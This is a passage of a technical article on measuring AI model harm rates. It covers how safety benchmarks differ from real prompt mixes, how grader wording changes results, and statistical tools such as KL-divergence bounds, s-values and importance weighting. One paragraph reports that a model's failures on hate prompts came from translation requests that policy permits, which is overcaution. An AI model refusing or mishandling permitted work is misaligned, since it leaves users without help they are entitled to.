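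Graders introduce a similar mismatch. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one model grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The measured harm rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on the same responses. If a stricter grader multiplied every category's rate by the same factor, R would change but the ranking of the gradients would not. In Zhang's data, however, the effect of the wording differed by category, shifting the harm rate by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright and not at all for harassment.

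One type of request within a category can also cause an error. On OpenAI's difficult hate prompts, GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the time, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, though such requests do not break its policies. Multiplying the 13.2% by hate's share of traffic would carry both the grading error and the test's proportion of translation requests into R.

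### How representative are safety benchmarks?

Few benchmarks try to sample a defined population. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, taking whatever items were easy to get, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a random sample may come from the wrong source, such as exam questions or prompts written by a model.

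Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public chat collection. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the user queries. This confirms that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, though they were never designed to. Kaur notes that the comparison doesn't show whether they resemble real misuse attempts, and that no large public collection of real adversarial traffic appears to exist. For the gradient, this gap matters more than the mismatch with ordinary use, because 64% of all harm in the example depends on the failure rate for misuse attempts, which an outsider can measure only on imitated attempts.

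Many test prompts are also variations on a few templates, so they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test set is only as informative as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. The usual standard errors for r_k would then be too small by a factor of about 1.8.

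Benchmark designers do not seem to have a settled answer. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, which found a lack of clarity about how to handle threats to external validity, the extent to which results hold outside the test. Five interviews can't represent the field, but the finding is consistent with the sampling figures. Li and colleagues argue for integrating benchmarks with deployed systems, while *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends drawing test material from real conversations between users and chatbots.

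### What an outside evaluator can conclude

A clean test result proves nothing about deployment without some assumption about how the test prompts relate to the prompts users send. Kaur argues that all the harm could lie in a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test and very common in use, so a model could pass the test and still fail most of its users. An outsider's conclusions about deployment must therefore be conditional on stated assumptions.

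If the harm rates in the example are right but the shares are completely unknown, R could be anywhere from 5 to 20,000 per 100,000. Rough limits on the shares narrow this range. If misuse attempts make up between 0.01% and 1% of traffic, sensitive and dual-use prompts keep their assumed shares, and ordinary prompts make up the rest, R lies between 13 and 211 per 100,000. Public chat logs could suggest such limits. According to OpenAI, rates of undesirable behaviour estimated from one collection, WildChat, are on average within roughly a factor of three of production rates. A category missing from the test widens the range by its whole share of traffic, so leaving out 1% of prompts could hide up to 1,000 harmful responses per 100,000.

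The ranking of assumptions by their effect on the harm rate can be more reliable than the estimated rate itself. With the same shares for sensitive and dual-use prompts, misuse attempts have a larger gradient than dual-use prompts whenever misuse attempts exceed about 0.022% of traffic. An outside evaluator can publish that threshold, and the developer, who knows the real share of misuse attempts, can check whether it is above the threshold.

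Another kind of bound limits how far the mix as a whole can move. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, describe how to find the highest and lowest values of an estimate when the distribution of one feature shifts by at most a given KL divergence and the distribution of everything else given that feature stays fixed. For the category mix in the example, with a limit of 0.0004 nats, R can range from about 16 to 52 per 100,000. To choose the limit, they suggest measuring the divergence between real datasets, such as surveys from different countries. For prompts, these could be two public chat collections.

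These bounds assume that the harm rates measured within each category also hold in deployment. Lin and colleagues allow for hidden differences by bounding the bias with a product of measurable and assumed quantities. They measure how badly the observed features predict the model's errors and how uneven the importance weights are, and they assume how strongly hidden features affect the errors and the weights. An evaluator can choose plausible values for these assumptions by leaving out an observed feature and checking how much it would have mattered. In their test with GPT-4.1, adjusting only for observed features gave over-optimistic estimates on both sets of altered mathematics problems. The worst-case bound reached the true result only when they assumed the hidden features had a strong enough effect, and they needed the true result to know how strong that effect had to be.

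The assumed prompt mix can also change which of two models appears safer. Suppose a second model produces 10,000 harmful responses per 100,000 misuse attempts, compared with the first model's 20,000, but 20 per 100,000 ordinary prompts, compared with the first model's 5. On the equal-shares test, the second model's overall rate is about half the first's, at 2,655 per 100,000 against 5,151. At the deployment shares, its rate is higher, at 35.9 against 31.35. The first model is safer as long as misuse attempts make up less than about 0.15% of traffic.

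Published evidence is mixed on how often such reversals happen. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on a general-knowledge benchmark in three ways, which changed their scores but not their ranking. However, the largest deliberate change only doubled the weight of scientific subjects, while the weights in the harm example differ by a factor of 970. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that safety benchmarks for AI agents rank models in contradictory ways. Those benchmarks also differ in their scoring and simulated environments, so the mix of prompts may not be the main cause.

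An evaluator can also state how much selection bias would change which prompt type has the largest gradient. If difficult dual-use prompts in the test set fail at 5,000 per 100,000, dual-use prompts have the largest gradient unless selection has inflated their failure rate by a factor of more than about 2.2. A developer could check for inflation of that size with even a small random sample of dual-use traffic. If the true rate were 500 per 100,000, a sample of 2,000 prompts would be expected to produce about 10 harmful responses, compared with 100 if the test rate were representative.

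## Which assumption about users changes the harm rate most?

The assumption with the largest gradient isn't necessarily the first one to check. In the four-category example, the gradient is 20.0 per 100,000 for misuse attempts and 4.2 for dual-use prompts. Both are measured per unit of category log-weight, but the developer may know one log-weight much better than the other. For assumptions such as conversation length, the size of the gradient also depends on a partly arbitrary choice of unit.

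Suppose the developer has counted misuse attempts carefully and knows their share to within a factor of 1.2, but the dual-use share could be wrong by a factor of 5 because people disagree on what counts as dual-use. Multiplying each gradient by the natural logarithm of its factor gives the implied change in R.

| Share that may be wrong | Gradient, per 100,000 | Possible error | Logarithm of the factor | Implied change in R, per 100,000 |
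|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 20.0 | factor of 1.2 | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| Borderline dual-use | 4.2 | factor of 5 | 1.61 | 6.8 |
| Emotionally sensitive | 1.4 | factor of 2 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

Dual-use prompts now matter most. With misuse attempts at 1.2, the order reverses once the dual-use factor exceeds about 2.4. (A fivefold change is too large for a straight-line estimate, and a dual-use share of 4.5% would really add 17 per 100,000, but the order is the same.)

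The table leaves out ordinary prompts because their share is whatever the other three leave over.

### Scaling by the plausible error

Glynn gives the argument behind this calculation, for a queue whose arrival and service rates an analyst has estimated from data. In the notation used here, let θ* be the true value of the assumptions, θ̂ the value the evaluator uses, and R̂ the harm rate estimated from graded responses. The total error is then

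R̂(θ̂) − R(θ*) = [R̂(θ̂) − R(θ̂)] + [R(θ̂) − R(θ*)].

The first bracket is the error from grading a limited number of responses. The second is the input error, which comes from wrong assumptions and would remain even with infinitely many graded responses. When the parameter errors θ̂ − θ* are small, the input error is approximately the sum of each parameter's error times its gradient. If g is the vector of gradients and Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameter errors, the variance of the input error is approximately gᵀΣg.

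This also helps an evaluator decide what to spend money on. If each factor in the table is a range of two standard deviations either way, and the errors are independent, the input error has a standard deviation of 3.9 per 100,000. With 100,000 random prompts, the grading error is 5.6 and the total is 6.8. Grading ten times as many prompts reduces the total to 4.3, but no amount of grading can take it below 3.9. At that stage, settling the definition of dual-use would help more, since narrowing its factor from 5 to 2 reduces the total from 4.3 to 3.0.

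Errors in different shares are often correlated. If one classifier assigns both labels, mislabeling a misuse attempt as dual-use lowers the misuse share and raises the dual-use share. With a correlation of −0.5 between those two errors, the input error falls from 3.9 to 3.0. It would increase if the correlation were positive, for instance because a new group of customers sends more of both kinds of prompt.

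The plausible error is the weak point of this ranking. If the developer estimates every share from the same 10,000 hand-labelled prompts, and sampling is the only source of error, about 10 of those prompts are misuse attempts and 90 are dual-use. The relative errors are then 32% for misuse attempts and 11% for dual-use prompts. These errors imply changes of 6.3 and 0.4 per 100,000, so misuse attempts come first by a wide margin. The reversal therefore depends on the developer having a real reason to trust the misuse share more, and the evaluator should record that reason next to the factor.

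### Scaling by equal divergence

When nobody can say how wrong an assumed share might be, an alternative is to shift every assumption by the same statistical amount and compare the resulting harm rates.

*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) describes a method of this kind for failure probabilities. The method moves the mean of one input by a chosen amount. Many distributions have the new mean, so the method uses the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original, which is an exponential tilt. Reweighting the existing simulation runs then gives the new failure probability. The sensitivity index is the proportional rise in the failure probability. If the probability falls, the index is minus the proportional rise that would undo the fall, so halving and doubling give indices of equal size.

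KL divergence determines the shape of the shifted distribution here, but not the size of the shift. In an example about a river flooding a dyke, Lemaître and colleagues moved each mean by the same number of standard deviations, but they treat the choice of an "equivalent" shift as an open problem. Changing each mean by the same percentage doesn't solve it. They point out that if two normally distributed inputs both have a variance of 1 but means of 1 and 10,000, a 10% change moves the first mean by 0.1 standard deviations and the second by 1,000 standard deviations.

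Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis for the Uncertainty Quantification*, object that the same shift can produce very different divergences for different distributions. In the prompt example, raising the mean of the misuse label by one standard deviation takes misuse attempts from 0.1% to 3.3% of traffic, a divergence of 0.08 nats. The same step takes emotionally sensitive prompts from 2% to 16%, a divergence of 0.20 nats. Gauchy and colleagues instead compare inputs by shifting each one's distribution by the same *Fisher distance*, which measures how easily an analyst can tell two distributions apart from a finite sample and does not depend on how the distributions are parameterized.

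For small shifts, equal Fisher distance and equal KL divergence amount to the same thing. If a parameter moves by δ, the KL divergence is approximately

½ · δ² · Var(s),

where Var(s) is the variance of the score, also called the Fisher information. A budget of η nats therefore allows a shift of √(2η/Var(s)), and the harm rate changes by

|dR/dθ| · √(2η / Var(s)).

*Fisher-Rao distance between truncated distributions and robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2024) criticises the earlier method of Gauchy and colleagues as inaccurate because it estimates the Fisher information by random sampling. Category shares don't require this sampling, because the Fisher information for a log-weight (the variance of its score) is exactly w(1 − w), where w is the category's share.

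| Prompt category | Gradient, per 100,000 | Standard deviation of the score | Change in R for 0.001 nats, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 20.0 | 0.032 | 28.3 |
| Borderline dual-use | 4.2 | 0.094 | 2.0 |
| Emotionally sensitive | 1.4 | 0.140 | 0.4 |

On this scale, misuse attempts matter 14 times as much as dual-use prompts. They matter about 5 times as much using the raw gradients, and about half as much using the plausible errors. The rarer a category is, the fewer nats it takes to multiply its share by a given factor.

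Borrowing these methods from engineering calls for caution. *Sensitivity Analysis Using Perturbed-Law Based Indices for Quantiles* (Sueur, Iooss and Delage, 2017) studies a hydraulic system with nine uncertain physical constants, for which experts could supply only upper and lower bounds. Each constant has one true value, and its assigned distribution describes the experts' ignorance, so a shift of one standard deviation is in proportion to what they don't know. A prompt distribution instead describes real variety among prompts. The standard deviation of the misuse label is 3.2 percentage points because a few prompts are misuse attempts and most are not, and it does not measure how well the developer knows the 0.1% misuse share.

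Shifts in traffic with equal divergence are equally hard to detect. If traffic moves by 0.001 nats and the developer labels 1,000 new prompts, those labels provide on average one nat of evidence for the new mix, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is only weak evidence. The table therefore ranks assumptions by how much harm a change in each could add before the developer is likely to notice. This helps in planning monitoring, but it doesn't show which assumptions are probably wrong.

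### The worst case within a KL budget

The shift could also involve every prompt at once. To find the most damaging one, give each prompt a new probability p(x)·[1 + ε·u(x)], where u(x) averages zero and ε is small. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is approximately ½·ε²·Var(u), and the harm rate changes by ε·Cov(h, u). A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the change is at most ε·sd(h)·sd(u). Setting the divergence equal to the budget η makes ε·sd(u) equal to √(2η), which gives

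largest increase in R ≈ √(2 · η · Var(h)).

The increase reaches this limit when u(x) is proportional to h(x) − R, so the worst shift adds weight to prompts in proportion to how far their risk exceeds the average.

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) proves this result and extends it to long sequences of random events. It also shows that no single parameter can shift the estimate further for the same small divergence.

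The harm rate rises more if the shift can reweight individual interactions, including those in which the model happened to give a harmful response, than if it can change only the four category shares. With a budget of 0.001, the increase is about 79 per 100,000 in the first case and about 28 per 100,000 in the second. The first increase depends on the standard deviation of the yes-or-no grade, √(R(1 − R)), which is 1,770 per 100,000. The second depends on the standard deviation of the category harm rates around R, which is 634 per 100,000.

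The figure of 79 is too pessimistic for changes in user behavior, since users can choose their prompts but not the model's random choice of words. When only one source of randomness is in doubt, Lam first averages the outcome over the others, which here means replacing the grade with its average for each prompt, h(x). If users could shift between any individual prompts, the worst case would therefore lie between 28 and 79, depending on how much risk varies among prompts in the same category. It would equal 79 only if every prompt either always or never produced harm.

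Both figures are first-order approximations. Lam's exact solution, which weights each outcome in proportion to exp(β·h) with β chosen to use up the budget, gives increases of 108 and 34. In the best case, the approximation subtracts 79 from 31.35 and gives a negative harm rate, which is impossible.

Relative to their size, small probabilities are more sensitive to changes in the assumed distribution. In Lam's queue example, adding servers reduced the probability of a long wait from 0.52 to 0.08, but the worst-case change per unit of √η, divided by that probability, rose from 3.2 to 11.5. This ratio is about 80 for the harm rate in the example when the shift can reweight individual interactions.

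The choice of budget is a judgement, but Lam suggests that it should reflect the statistical uncertainty in the inputs. With four categories, the shares in a random sample of 1,500 labelled prompts differ from the true shares by roughly 0.001 nats on average. A budget of 0.001 nats therefore suits a developer whose shares come from about that many prompts and who expects no later change. It also allows misuse attempts to rise from 0.1% to 0.27% of traffic, or dual-use prompts from 0.9% to 1.35%. A developer who finds either change easy to imagine needs a larger budget.

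Any finite KL budget excludes mixes that contain prompts missing from the assumed mix. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of such worst-case problems, notes that the KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to outcomes the original rules out.

### Errors that act together

Several assumptions may be wrong at once, and their effects can add up or cancel. Yang (2023), in *A General Framework for Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis with Respect to Distribution Parameters*, looks for the combination of parameter changes with the largest effect. The method starts with a table r, whose entries are the proportional derivatives of several outcomes with respect to each parameter, d log R_k/dθ_j. If Δ is a list of small changes in the parameters, the sum of the squared proportional changes in the outcomes is

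Δᵀ (r rᵀ) Δ.

For a fixed total size of Δ, the harm rate changes most when Δ points along the leading eigenvector of the matrix r rᵀ, which is the direction that the matrix stretches most without turning.

With a single harm rate, the matrix's only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the gradient divided by its length, so the method adds no information beyond the gradient. It becomes informative when a developer tracks several kinds of harm. Suppose the harm in the example consists of help with wrongdoing and damage to users in distress.

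| Prompt category | Help with wrongdoing, per 100,000 | Damage to distressed users, per 100,000 | Leading direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 2 | −0.81 | −0.22 |
| Emotionally sensitive | 0 | 100 | +0.14 | +0.83 |
| Borderline dual-use | 500 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 20,000 | 0 | +0.56 | −0.49 |
| **All prompts** | **27.4** | **3.9** | | |

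The last two columns give changes in the log-weights. A step of 0.1 in the leading direction mostly replaces ordinary prompts with misuse attempts. It raises help with wrongdoing by 11% and damage to distressed users by 4.5%. A step of the same size in the second direction replaces misuse attempts with emotionally sensitive prompts, which lowers help with wrongdoing by 2% and raises damage to distressed users by 5%. The total harm rate then falls by about 1%, so a developer who tracks only the total would miss the increase in damage to distressed users.

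These directions depend on how step size is measured. Yang notes that the matrix changes when the analyst rewrites or rescales the parameters, and allows a weighting matrix in the constraint to reflect the cost or difficulty of each change. Weighting by the inverse of the error covariance Σ makes the largest squared change in R proportional to gᵀΣg, the variance of Glynn's input error. Weighting by the Fisher information of the prompt distribution instead moves each log-weight in proportion to r_k − R, which is the worst case under a small limit on KL divergence.

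Yang's own KL constraint applies to the distribution of a system's outputs. In one example, an offshore pipe exposed to waves, two metal-fatigue coefficients dominated the constrained ranking because they affect whether the pipe fails but not the responses covered by the constraint. Changing them therefore did not count toward the KL limit. An evaluator who constrains topic shares but not language shares would likewise find that the language mix matters most.

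### The smallest shift that overturns a conclusion

All of these scalings require someone to choose the size of a shift. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that people find it easier to say how much harm they will tolerate. Their stability measure is the smallest KL divergence that takes an average cost up to a chosen threshold y:

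I_y = the largest value, over all λ, of λ·y − log(average of e^{λh}).

A computer can find this by searching over one number, λ. It has been compared with the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where the evidence was convincing because only an implausibly strong hidden factor could have explained it away.

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) uses nearly the same quantity. The s-value is e to the power −D, where D is the smallest KL divergence that brings a parameter to zero. It is close to 1 if a tiny shift is enough and close to 0 if the sign of the parameter is stable. A quantity that is always positive has an s-value of 0, so the s-value of a harm rate would be reassuring but uninformative. The evaluator should instead subtract the tolerated rate y from the harm rate R and find the smallest shift that brings R − y to zero.

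If the shift may reweight individual yes-or-no grades, the smallest shift that reaches the tolerated rate depends only on R and y. For R = 31.35 and a tolerated rate of 50 per 100,000, it is 0.00005 nats whichever prompts cause the harm, so it can't show which assumption matters most. Gupta and Rothenhäusler's directional s-value can, because it lets the distribution of one variable change and holds the distribution of everything else given that variable fixed. Taking one category label at a time as that variable gives these results.

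| Share that moves | Assumed share | Share at which R reaches 50 per 100,000 | KL divergence, nats | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse attempts | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.00034 | 0.9997 |
| Borderline dual-use | 0.9% | 4.8% | 0.043 | 0.96 |
| Emotionally sensitive | 2% | 29% | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The third column is probably the most useful part of this section for a developer, who can judge whether 0.19% or 4.8% is believable without understanding nats. The s-values are much less helpful. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they say the cutoff should depend on the shifts one expects. By the 0.6 cutoff, both the misuse share and the dual-use share are unstable, although the misuse share has to double and the dual-use share has to grow more than fivefold. A cutoff meant for ordinary statistical estimates is too strict when a rare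 category causes most of the harm.

Checking one share at a time can also miss the combined effect of several errors. With the plausible errors given earlier, misuse attempts could reach 0.12% of traffic, which makes R 35.3, and dual-use prompts could reach 4.5%, which makes R 48.4. Either error alone leaves R below 50, but both together raise it to 53.1.

The same method tests comparisons between models. In the earlier two-model example, a shift in the prompt mix of only 0.00009 nats towards misuse attempts would make the harm rates equal. Namkoong and colleagues give a real case in which two classifiers trained to predict healthcare use were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

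Namkoong and colleagues prove that when costs have long tails, every estimator of stability becomes less accurate at high thresholds, because stability depends increasingly on extreme costs. This problem may arise with open-ended severity scores, which, unlike probabilities of harm, may have no upper limit.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also use the ranking to decide what data to collect. If the effect of a job programme in New York depends strongly on participants' ages, someone planning the same programme in Boston should find out the average age of job seekers there. Their method then reweights the New York data to match that average while changing the distribution as little as possible. A developer entering a new market could likewise measure the share of misuse attempts there and reweight its existing prompt data to match.

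### A procedure from labels to a ranking

Plausible errors are the best basis for deciding which assumption to check first, because they are the only scaling that uses what the developer knows. Equal divergence is a reasonable fallback. The threshold calculation is worth adding when a release decision depends on R staying below some value.

1. Write down the harm definition, the population of users, the assumed shares and the decision that the harm rate will inform. If there is a tolerated rate, fix it now.
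2. List the assumptions that may be wrong. For each one, choose a parameter and decide which prompts become rarer when others become more common.
3. Before looking at any gradient, record a plausible error for each parameter and the reason for it. Note which errors come from the same source and are likely to be correlated.
4. Label every prompt with the relevant features, have people check a sample of the labels, and correct for known labelling errors.
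5. Generate and grade the responses. If the budget allows a choice, set a minimum number of prompts for every category.
6. Compute the importance weight of each prompt if the sample does not follow the assumed mix. Then estimate R and, for each parameter, the average of weight × grade × score. Count the harmful cases in each category.
7. Multiply each gradient by its plausible error. For parameters without one, use √(2η/Var(s)) with a common η, and rank them separately, since the two sets of numbers answer different questions.
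8. For the highest-ranked category shares, recompute R directly from the category rates at both ends of the plausible range, and then with several shares changed together. This catches cases in which the straight-line estimate misleads.
9. Run a bootstrap. Draw a new sample of the same size from the graded prompts, with replacement, and repeat steps 6 and 7. If the test fixed the number of prompts per category, redraw within each category. If many prompts come from one template or one conversation, redraw them as a group. Do this at least 1,000 times.
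10. Report the middle 95% of the bootstrap values for each implied change, along with how often each assumption came first.

The bootstrap measures only sampling error and holds the plausible errors fixed, so the evaluator should also repeat step 7 with narrower and wider ranges. A break-even value summarizes the result. Here, dual-use prompts rank first if their share is uncertain by more than a factor of 2.4.

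### When the ranking is too uncertain to report

With 100,000 random prompts, the implied changes in the example's harm rate are 3.6 ± 0.8 per 100,000 for misuse attempts and 6.8 ± 3.4 for dual-use prompts. Dual-use prompts would rank first in only about 82% of such samples. With 25,000 prompts from each category, the errors fall to 0.05 for misuse attempts and 0.6 for dual-use prompts, and the order is no longer in doubt.

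A reasonable rule is to call two assumptions tied if they swap ranks in more than 5% of bootstrap samples. Lemaître and colleagues report such a tie in a flood simulation with a failure probability of 86 per 100,000, estimated from 100,000 runs. River flow and riverbed friction clearly mattered most, but the intervals for the upstream and downstream riverbed levels overlapped, and they drew no firm conclusion about those two. An evaluator can often do the same, naming the top assumption or pair and leaving the rest unranked.

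The bootstrap shares a weakness with the standard error formula, because if a category has no harmful cases, every redrawn sample has none either. Gauchy and colleagues face a similar problem when they reweight a small set of simulation runs. Based on numerical tests, they require at least 10 runs beyond the perturbed value they are estimating. Ten harmful cases per category is a sensible minimum here, though it appears untested for language models. In the example, a random sample would need about 220,000 prompts to reach that minimum for dual-use prompts and 500,000 for emotionally sensitive ones. If a category has fewer than ten harmful cases, the evaluator should give an upper limit for its effect and leave it out of the ranking.

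Grading more responses does not help if the ranking of assumptions depends on how wrong each one could plausibly be, and nobody can justify that estimate. If one expert thinks the dual-use share is uncertain by a factor of 2 and another says 5, they will disagree about which assumption matters most, however many responses the evaluator grades. More grading also does not help if the test prompts in a category may be much harder than users' prompts. In either case, the evaluator should publish the gradients and break-even values without a ranking, and label a random sample of dual-use traffic before trying to rank the assumptions again.

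## How large a change in the prompt mix can the gradient predict?

A gradient describes small changes, but developers also need to plan for large ones, such as misuse attempts doubling after a product launch or rising tenfold in a new market. The gradient predicts a change of any size exactly if the evaluator measures it as a category's share of traffic and the harm rate within each category stays the same. If the evaluator uses log-odds instead, the prediction quickly becomes inaccurate as the change grows.

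### A straight line in shares, a curve in log-odds

Suppose misuse attempts rise to a share w of traffic and all other categories shrink in proportion. The other prompts keep the same mix among themselves, so their average harm rate stays at 11.36 per 100,000, and

R(w) = 20,000·w + 11.36·(1 − w) = 11.36 + 19,988.64·w.

The harm rate is a linear function of the share w. The evaluator gets the slope from graded responses by dividing the log-odds gradient, 19.97, by w(1 − w), which is 0.000999 at the assumed share of 0.1%. Doubling the share to 0.2% then gives a harm rate of 51.3 per 100,000, and a tenfold rise to 1% gives 211.

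The line is straight because R = Σ p(x)·h(x) is linear in the probabilities p(x). The rate also changes linearly as the mix moves towards any fully specified new mix. If a fraction t of traffic comes from a new population whose harm rate is R_new, the overall rate is (1 − t)·R + t·R_new.

A log-odds shift of δ multiplies the odds of a misuse attempt by e^δ, so the harm from misuse attempts grows roughly as 20·e^δ. The gradient predicts 20·(1 + δ).

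| Share of misuse attempts | True R, per 100,000 | First-order prediction in log-odds | Second-order prediction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 13.4 | −14.6 | 38.2 |
| 0.05% | 21.4 | 17.5 | 22.3 |
| 0.1% (assumed) | 31.35 | 31.35 | 31.35 |
| 0.2% | 51.3 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| 1% | 211 | 78 | 131 |

For a rare category, a first-order prediction from the log-odds gradient captures at least 90% of the change in harm only while the category's share rises by less than about 23%. Evaluators should therefore convert the gradient to the share scale before extrapolating.

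The conversion doesn't remove sampling error. With 100,000 random prompts, the estimate at a 1% share is 211 ± 45 per 100,000, because it is still based on about 20 harmful responses to misuse attempts. The conversion also assumes that the additional misuse attempts resemble the existing ones. If the share doubles because less skilled people start making attempts that succeed 5% of the time instead of 20%, R rises only to 36.3.

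### Adding a second-order term

Some shifts have no convenient share scale, and an evaluator may want to search over many shifts at once. For these cases, Thams and colleagues add a curvature term to the gradient. For a single shift with score s, their approximation is

R(δ) ≈ R + δ·Cov(h, s) + ½·δ²·Cov(h, s²).

If the feature depends on other features Z, the covariances are conditional on Z, as in the formula for the shift gradient. Two shifts, δ₁ and δ₂, add a cross term, δ₁·δ₂·Cov(h, s₁·s₂), which measures whether the two features are more harmful together than separately.

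In the example, Cov(h, s²) is 19.93 per 100,000. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction for a doubled misuse share from 45.2 to 50.0 per 100,000, close to the true 51.3. For a rare category, the second-order formula captures at least 90% of the change until the share reaches about 2.4 times its assumed value.

For large reductions in the share of misuse attempts, the correction can make the prediction worse. The corrected prediction is a quadratic that reaches its minimum when misuse attempts are 0.037% of traffic. Below that share, the predicted harm rate rises as misuse attempts fall. At 0.01%, the prediction is 38.2 per 100,000, while the true rate is 13.4.

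Thams and colleagues prove that, for a shift in one feature, the error is at most half the squared shift times the largest difference between the curvature at the assumed mix and the curvature anywhere between it and the new mix. For a doubled misuse share, this limit is 4.8 per 100,000 and the actual error is 1.3. For a tenfold rise, the limit is 465 and the actual error is 80, so the limit is almost uninformative. Calculating it also requires the curvature at mixes that the evaluator hasn't sampled.

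### Two experiments

The first experiment simulates the laboratory-testing example. Half the simulated patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, so a model can predict disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a test. Thams and colleagues raised or lowered the log-odds of testing by the same amount for every patient.

A small increase in testing made the predictions slightly better, but a large increase made them worse, and a decrease made them worse than an equal increase did. The gradient alone would have implied that more testing always helps. Among shifts of up to two units of log-odds in either direction, the quadratic correctly identified the worst one, which cuts testing from 50% of patients to about 16%.

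The expected loss in this simulation is linear in the testing rate of each group, sick and healthy. The curve appears because the rate among the sick starts at 73% and has little room to rise, so further increases in testing fall mostly on healthy patients. The same thing can happen when misuse attempts rise in several languages from different starting points. An evaluator who knows the harm rate in each group can avoid the problem by recalculating R from the new shares.

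The search in the second experiment was harder. The researchers trained a classifier to label the gender of computer-generated faces, then looked for changes in the mix of facial attributes that would lower its accuracy. They described these changes with 31 shift parameters, such as the log-odds of baldness among older women, and limited the overall length of the shift to 2. They repeated the search on 100 simulated validation sets of 1,000 faces each.

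Accuracy started at 91.2%. The shifts found by the quadratic method lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points for those found by maximising an importance-weighted estimate. The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs. It was also faster, taking 0.01 seconds per search compared with 2.14, because efficient algorithms exist for maximising a quadratic within a limit of this kind.

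The importance-weighted search also overestimated the drop in accuracy. It predicted 82.1% under the shifts it chose, but the true figure was 88.9%. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search overfitted by choosing shifts for which the estimate was noisy. When they used importance weights only to evaluate the quadratic method's shifts, the weights did as well as the quadratic.

For larger shifts, importance weighting predicted accuracy much better than the quadratic method did. With the limit on the shift raised from 2 to 10, actual accuracy under the shifts found by the quadratic method was 64.8%, while the quadratic method predicted 46.6% and importance weighting predicted 62.5%. At every size of shift tested, the most reliable evaluation came from finding the shift with the quadratic method and then estimating its effect with importance weighting.

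The face experiment was easier than a harm-rate analysis in two ways. First, each validation set contained about 88 misclassified faces, whereas 100,000 random prompts in the four-category example yield about 31 harmful responses. Second, the researchers made the original and shifted faces with the same image generator, so the shift did not change how faces with a given set of attributes looked. In a harm-rate analysis, users' prompts within a category may change when the mix does.

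### Importance weighting for large shifts

Importance weighting estimates the harm rate at the new mix without a linear or quadratic approximation. Lemaître and colleagues call their version "reverse" importance sampling because the analyst samples from the original distribution and reweights towards the changed one. For category shares, importance weighting is the same as recalculating R with the new shares and the observed harm rates.

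The drawback of importance weighting is its high variance. Thams and colleagues consider a case where the input is normally distributed, the loss is the input itself, and the shift moves the mean. For a shift of one standard deviation, the variance of a single term is 12.6 with importance weighting and 9.75 with the quadratic approximation. For a shift of three standard deviations, the variances are about 300,000 and 350. The weights grow exponentially with the input, so a few extreme samples determine the estimate.

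Yes-or-no features are different because they allow only two weights. In the paper's simulation of changed testing rates, the importance-weighted estimate stayed close to the truth for large shifts, but the quadratic estimate did not. The prompt example shows a similar pattern. At ten times the misuse share, 100,000 random prompts give 211 ± 45 per 100,000 by weighting and 131 ± 27 by the quadratic. The quadratic's smaller error bar does not make up for an estimate that is 80 per 100,000 too low.

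Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs about e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence from the new distribution to the sampled one. With far fewer samples, the estimate can be badly wrong.

But that result doesn't suit rare outcomes. For a tenfold rise in misuse attempts, D is 0.014 nats and e^D is 1.01, which would suggest that one prompt is enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore prove a second version for rare events, in which D is measured from the new distribution given that the event occurs. In the example, the required sample is then about 4,200 prompts, compared with 3,200 when the mix doesn't change. Even if every prompt became a misuse attempt, the required sample would be only 5,000 prompts, the number from the old mix that yields one harmful misuse response on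 average.

The estimate starts to work at these figures but is not yet precise. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many samples. The actual error often shrinks faster.

Predicting the effect of a large shift can require many more prompts when an assumption applies to every message. In the earlier example, users push back with probability 30% at each of 20 messages, and pushing back has no effect on harm. Raising that probability to 50% increases the required sample from 3,200 to about 18,000 prompts, because the divergences from the individual messages add up. At 70%, the required sample is about 2.8 million. With a much smaller sample, the evaluator would usually underestimate the harm rate, and the calculated standard error might not reveal the problem,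 since Chatterjee and Diaconis find that the variance of the weighted sample is an unreliable test of convergence.

### Prompts that the sample doesn't contain

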